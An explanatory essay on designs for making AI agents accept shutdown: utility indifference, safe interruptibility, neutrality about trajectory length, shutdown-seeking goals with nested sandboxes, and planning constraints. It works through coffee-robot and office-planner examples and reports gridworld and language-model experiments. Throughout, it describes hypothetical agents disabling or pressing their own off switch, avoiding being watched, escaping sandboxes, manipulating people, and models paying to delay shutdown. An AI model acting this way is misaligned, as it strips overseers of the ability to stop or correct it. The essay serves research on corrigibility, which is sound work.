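In MIRI's transcript of his talk, Soares adds a suspend button to the broom's scoring rule. While the button is off, the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron. Once the button is on, it scores 1 for suspending itself. Everything else scores 0. Pressing the button no longer ruins the broom's score, but the broom now has a reason to influence whether Mickey presses it, because filling the cauldron and suspending itself are unlikely to be equally easy. The broom could also meet the requirement to be "suspended" by building a second broom to carry the water and then switching itself off.

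The size of the reward for stopping has to be just right. Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for coffee and some other reward for shutting down when somebody presses its button. As before, there is a 2% chance of a press if the robot leaves the button alone. Disabling the button cuts that chance to 0.1% and slightly lowers the chance of coffee.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Press the button itself | Best choice |
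|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.500 | Disable |
| 0.98 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.980 | Leave |
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 | Press |

With these figures, the robot leaves the button alone only if the reward is between about 0.94 and 0.99. If disabling the button had no drawbacks, the range would shrink to a single value, 0.99. Soares and his co-authors prove that, in general, an agent will make sacrifices to prevent a press if the reward is too low and to cause one if it is too high. An agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that people press it.

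A reward that starts out right can also become wrong. If the robot finds the café closed, its chance of bringing coffee may fall to 10%, and shutting down for a reward of 0.98 is then much better than carrying on.

Utility indifference solves this by adjusting the reward as the robot's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI would normally have a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so he asked what would happen if it were indifferent. In the version that Soares and his co-authors study, an agent that shuts down after a press receives

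shutdown score + expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score.

The second term adds the value the robot expected from bringing the coffee, and the third subtracts the value it expected from shutting down. On average, the robot then does equally well whether or not somebody presses the button, even after it finds the café closed.

Soares and his co-authors prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that it won't give up any of its task score to change the chance of a press. Until somebody presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like one that is certain nobody ever will.

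That certainty makes the agent neglect its off switch. Soares and his co-authors imagine an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to stop when somebody presses the button, but it wouldn't if doing so were at all inconvenient, however dangerous the machines would be after a shutdown. In his talk, Soares added that such a system would readily approve an update that deleted every reference to the button as dead code.

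The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad luck. In another of their examples, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. Suppose the agent builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task score without a press is 10. The agent receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so building the arm is worth 10 even though it doesn't make heads more likely.

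Soares and his co-authors think a different way of calculating the compensation might solve the coin problem. They consider the neglected switch harder to fix, because an agent that acts purely on its task before a press can't also make sacrifices to keep its switch working. *Absolutist AI* (2023) says the balance that indifference requires is almost impossible to achieve. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) gives a more optimistic assessment of a later design, saying that it gives the agent an incentive to avoid building sub-agents that people can't stop. That design needs further measures to keep the agent from pressing or disabling the button, and the paper mentions a case where an agent that meets all the requirements may still lobby people for other reasons.

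### Learning as if nobody had interrupted

A robot can learn to avoid interruption without planning to. Suppose a robot can walk to the café along the corridor past its owner's desk or down the back stairs, where its owner can't see it. The corridor always leads to coffee if nobody steps in, and the stairs do 80% of the time. During training, the owner stops the robot on half of its trips along the corridor. If the robot learns from what actually happened, it will value the corridor at 0.5 and the stairs at 0.8, so it will take the stairs.

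Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their result depends on how a learning rule values a step. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning rule, adds the step's immediate reward to the value of the best next step. SARSA, a similar rule, instead uses the value of the next step the agent actually takes.

When the owner turns the robot back, she changes what it does next but not what would have been best. Q-learning therefore still assigns the corridor a value of 1, while SARSA assigns it 0.5. Updating SARSA with the step the robot would have chosen without the intervention fixes this. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists Q-learning and a modified version of SARSA as safely interruptible in its review of earlier proposals.

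The result covers interruptions that replace the agent's action with another one, but not a shutdown that the learning program records as a possible outcome of taking the corridor. In that case, half of the trips along the corridor end in shutdown with no coffee, so Q-learning also values the corridor at 0.5. Q-learning would also learn to press the button in Russell's toy problem, where the human's power to switch the agent off is part of the environment.

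The result also does not cover a planner that can predict interruptions. If the robot's model of the office includes its owner's habits, the robot can work out that she will probably turn it back, even if it has never learned this from experience. It then compares guarded and plain plans as before.

Ignoring interruptions also makes the robot less useful when the interruptions are mistakes. If the owner keeps turning the robot back by accident, it will keep choosing the corridor and bring coffee half of the time, although it could bring coffee 80% of the time by taking the stairs.

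### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's theorems about shutdown assume that an agent can compare all of its options. His proposed solution is to train agents that don't meet this assumption. Such an agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down and its length is how long that takes. The coffee robot would prefer ten minutes with coffee to ten minutes without, but it would have no preference between five minutes without coffee and ten minutes with it.

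Here, an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with these preferences never makes a sacrifice just to shift the probability of shutdown from one time to another. Cullen and her co-authors say such an agent acts roughly as you might if you were certain you couldn't affect your chance of dying at each moment.

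Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function for training such agents. The agent repeats the same small task many times, and a trajectory length earns less the more often the agent has already chosen it. For a coin worth c, the reward is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the index of the current run, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of this length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

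Suppose λ is 0.9 and an agent with two available lengths has chosen the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the factor multiplying c/m is 0.9², or 0.81, for the long trajectory and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for the short one. The agent would do better to switch, but it can't observe or remember its earlier choices. So its best policy is to choose between the lengths with equal probability in every run and then collect as many coins as it can in the time it has.

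Cullen and her co-authors tested this on small gridworlds, each with a button that delays shutdown. In one of them, the agent has two moves and can reach a coin worth 2. If it presses the button, it has three moves and can reach a coin worth 4. They measured two things:

- *Neutrality* is the randomness of the agent's choice of length, measured as Shannon entropy. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.
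- *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

The agent above gets full marks on both if it presses the button half of the time and always collects the best coin it can reach. The experiments used 976 gridworlds for training and 200 unfamiliar ones for testing, with two standard learning methods, PPO and A2C. An online summary, *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, gives these test results:

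| Agent | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A Neutrality of 0.75 is about as random as choosing one of two lengths 79% of the time. The higher Usefulness was a surprise. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training gridworlds but worse on the unfamiliar ones. Cullen and her co-authors suspect that choosing at random kept the other agents from learning the training gridworlds too closely.

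They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices, then tested them on a kind of choice that had not appeared in training, in which the models could accept lower scores to delay shutdown. In one example, a model drafts a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, which would leave a draft that scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, which would leave a draft that scores 9. The model can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but the effort lowers both scores by one point. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it. A model that satisfied Thornley's condition would not, because its draft would be worse whether the shutdown came early or late.

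Training roughly halved how likely the models were, on average, to pay for a delay. Qwen's probability started at 0.62 and fell to 0.30, while Llama's started at 0.42 and fell to 0.23. Before training, delaying shutdown was each model's most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterward it almost never was. But a model that picks its answers at random according to these probabilities would still delay shutdown fairly often. At 0.30 per choice, it would do so at least once in five independent choices about 83% of the time.

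Thorstad objects that an agent like this is worse at its job. Suppose an agent can collect 2 coins in a short trajectory or 100 in a long one. An agent that always presses the button collects 100. A fully neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 51 on average, yet both get the maximum score for Usefulness. The loss has no upper limit, because the long trajectory could contain any number of coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for tax evasion or not, and that in both cases he is better off if he hasn't paid. The man overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely, and the agent similarly ignores its power to lengthen the trajectory.

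Cullen and her co-authors had already acknowledged that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They wrote that the expected number of coins would match that sense better, but an agent could score well on it only by preferring longer trajectories, and such an agent is liable to resist shutdown. They also expect the random choices to matter less in deployment, where an agent can rarely be certain how long it will run and so would treat the chances of shutdown as fixed and work as well as it could.

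Even then, the agent could give up something its owner wants. Suppose the coffee robot needs ten minutes for its errand, and its battery will last either eight minutes or twenty. Charging for a minute would make twenty more likely. If the battery lasts eight minutes, there is no coffee whether or not the robot charges, and if it lasts twenty, charging only delays the coffee. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the neutral robot therefore skips the charger, although almost any owner would want it to charge.

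The proposal also does not cover correction. If a trip for tea and a trip for coffee both take ten minutes, the robot can still prefer coffee and so have a reason to ignore a call asking for tea.

### Making shutdown the goal

A robot whose main goal is to shut down has no reason to resist being switched off. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson propose giving an AI this goal. They see it as a kind of tripwire, because an AI capable enough to escape people's control would use that ability to shut itself down before it harmed anyone. Until then, people could get useful work out of the AI by offering to switch it off in return. The coffee robot would bring the coffee because its owner had promised to switch it off afterward.

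In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes putting the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and just outside it is a simple button that shuts the AI down at once. Any ability that would worry people should be enough to break out of the inner sandbox. For example, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down when visited, so that an AI that gained free access to the web would immediately use it to stop. They could also open the inner sandbox to an AI that solves a set of puzzles about what people are thinking, because that skill might also make it good at manipulating people. An AI that can't break out to shut itself down would pursue its secondary goal of being helpful.

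An AI with this goal may still do harm to get itself shut down. Conitzer notes that it could blow up the world, or create other powerful AIs to make sure it stayed off. The owner's promise to the coffee robot creates a milder version of this problem. If spilling coffee on her makes her reach for the button sooner than serving it would, the robot has a reason to spill it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that this kind of manipulation is not so serious.

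Solving the inner sandbox's puzzles also has to be easier than manipulating people. Otherwise, the AI may gain a dangerous ability before it can reach the button. Conitzer also worries that people might respond to each shutdown by restarting the AI with a stronger inner sandbox, until it no longer gave any warning. Or they might depend on the AI for years before it discovered how to switch itself off, leaving them without it.

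Giving a robot the goal of being shut down doesn't make it accept every kind of interruption. If its owner has promised to switch it off when it brings coffee, a stranger who buys the last cup delays the shutdown. The robot then has a reason to stop the stranger, just as a robot whose goal was to bring coffee would.

### Rules that a plan may not break

The designs so far change what a planner tries to achieve, but designers can also limit the steps it may use. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) give the example of a program that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they introduce "dont-disturb" constraints, conditions that no step in a plan may make false. Here the condition could be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape.

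Before the planner adds a step, it compares each of the step's effects with each constraint. If an effect might break a constraint, the planner has four options:

- *Disavow*: if the effect was already true at the start, add the step, because it changes nothing.
- *Confront*: if the step has the effect only in certain circumstances, make sure that those circumstances don't arise.
- *Evade*: add something that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it.
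- *Refuse*: leave the step out and look for another way.

These constraints take priority over the user's orders, so a planner that finds no permitted way to free up disk space must refuse the request. For the coffee robot, the condition could be that its off switch works. The robot could then never disable the switch, no matter how much doing so would improve its chance of getting the coffee. The comparisons are quick. But Weld and Etzioni warn that ruling out steps may force the planner to search much longer for a plan, possibly without ever finding one.

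A dont-disturb constraint forbids only new violations. If the switch was already broken when the errand began, the robot need not repair it. The robot may also set out while the owner is on the phone, because the switch still works. Designers could forbid that too, but only if they anticipated it. *Absolutist AI* likewise argues that systems bound by fixed duties will look for loopholes, so designers have to specify the duties precisely and train the systems to follow them.

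Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the planner knows everything relevant about its surroundings, can predict exactly what each step will do, and is the only source of change. The last assumption fits interruption poorly, since an interruption is a change that somebody else makes. Weld and Etzioni listed weakening these assumptions as one of the most important open problems.

More recent proposals rank safety requirements above the task instead of forbidding particular effects. Benavoli and colleagues suggest a lexicographic order, in which the robot first compares options by how well they comply with a shutdown instruction and considers helpfulness only to break ties. No amount of helpfulness can then outweigh an order to stop. They consider this requirement easier to specify than a moral rule such as "don't kill" because it is less ambiguous. But a robot could still meet the requirement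 while preventing shutdown instructions from reaching it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further and gives four requirements priority over the ordinary task. One is that the agent's policy must not change the predicted chance that a shutdown succeeds. This would rule out disabling the switch even if nobody had yet asked the robot to stop.

Asking a robot to leave the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged is safer than asking it to make that chance as high as possible. A robot that put the highest chance above everything else might never leave for the café, because its owner can reach the button most easily while the robot is beside her desk. Soares and his co-authors warn of a similar problem with telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else. It could use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it was still able to shut down.

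### Do these designs help when people carry out the plan?

Utility indifference, neutrality about trajectory length and a shutdown goal all concern how long the planner runs. In the example of the office's yearly coffee supply, they would still leave Plan B, the contract with a cancellation fee, ahead of Plan A by 0.881 to 0.81, because the office would have to pay the fee to cancel whether or not anybody switches the planner off.

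They do help with Plan C, in which the manager consults the planner every month and moving the supplier records makes the planner harder to retire. An indifferent planner would score the plan as if nobody were going to retire the planner, so it would gain nothing by moving the records.

A designer could instead apply indifference to the people who carry out the plan. If the office abandoned a plan, the planner would then receive the score it would have expected had the office kept going. If offices are equally likely to quit whether or not the plan is going well, Plan A scores 0.90 and Plan B 0.89, the same as if the planner assumed that people follow the plan. The planner therefore has no reason to include the fee.

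But offices often quit because a plan is failing, and then the problem with the coin returns. In the earlier example, 100 offices tried Plan A, ten gave up, and 88 of the other 90 succeeded, so the indifferent score is 88 out of 90, or about 0.98. The planner could raise it to 1 without producing any more coffee by adding a rule that made every failing office quit.

Safe interruptibility can help a planner that learns from records of past plans. When an office gives up in March, the planner should value the step of ordering beans monthly by the best way to continue from there, rather than conclude that the step was bad. It has to learn how best to continue from offices that did. As with the robot, this doesn't help if the planner can already predict that people will give up.

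Neutrality about length carries over better if length means the number of months people follow the plan. If the office stops early, neither plan supplies coffee for the whole year. If it continues, Plan A is slightly more likely to succeed. The planner therefore chooses Plan A and doesn't pay for a contract just to keep people following the plan. However, Thornley's condition applies only when both options leave all the same lengths possible, so it would not rule out a first step that made quitting impossible. Switching from coffee to tea in June also doesn't change the length, so the planner could still favour a plan that made this switch difficult.

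A shutdown goal helps least. If the company promises to switch the planner off once the office has had coffee for a year, the planner's best choice is again Plan B, the plan most likely to last the year. Conitzer considers an AI that communicates only through text. He acknowledges that it might manipulate people, but argues that the same ability should also let it open the inner sandbox. But suggesting a cancellation fee takes no unusual ability, so a planner could do it without being able to reach the button.

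Constraints on the plan transfer most directly, because they apply to its steps no matter who carries them out. The manager could require that the office can always cancel for no more than 5% of the price. This excludes Plan B and lowers the chance of success once people have accepted the plan from 0.881 to 0.81. Some of that loss results from leaving people free to change their minds, and it is smaller if people mostly quit when the plan is failing anyway.

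A constraint can also catch a combination of steps, but only if the planner models time correctly. In the plan for replacing the coffee machine, the manager might require that the order never becomes final before the staff know about it. Ordering on Monday doesn't break this constraint, because the office can still cancel. The order becomes final when the deadline passes at noon on Thursday, so a planner that treats its own steps as the only source of change would find no step to reject. The planner has to count the deadline as a delayed effect of placing the order. It could then avoid breaking the constraint by moving the email to Tuesday.

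The people carrying out a plan also need to know how to stop it. *The Law of Stop* observes that when many actors share control, a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. If the manager switches off the planner on Friday, the plumber will still arrive on Saturday unless the manager cancels the visit. She also has to return the new machine and perhaps ask the charity for the old one. Soares and his co-authors raise a similar problem with an agent that has begun to construct a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the work could keep parts of the agent running for days. A constraint could therefore require every plan to include instructions for stopping at each stage, such as whom to call and which valve to close, so that people can abandon the plan without the planner's help.
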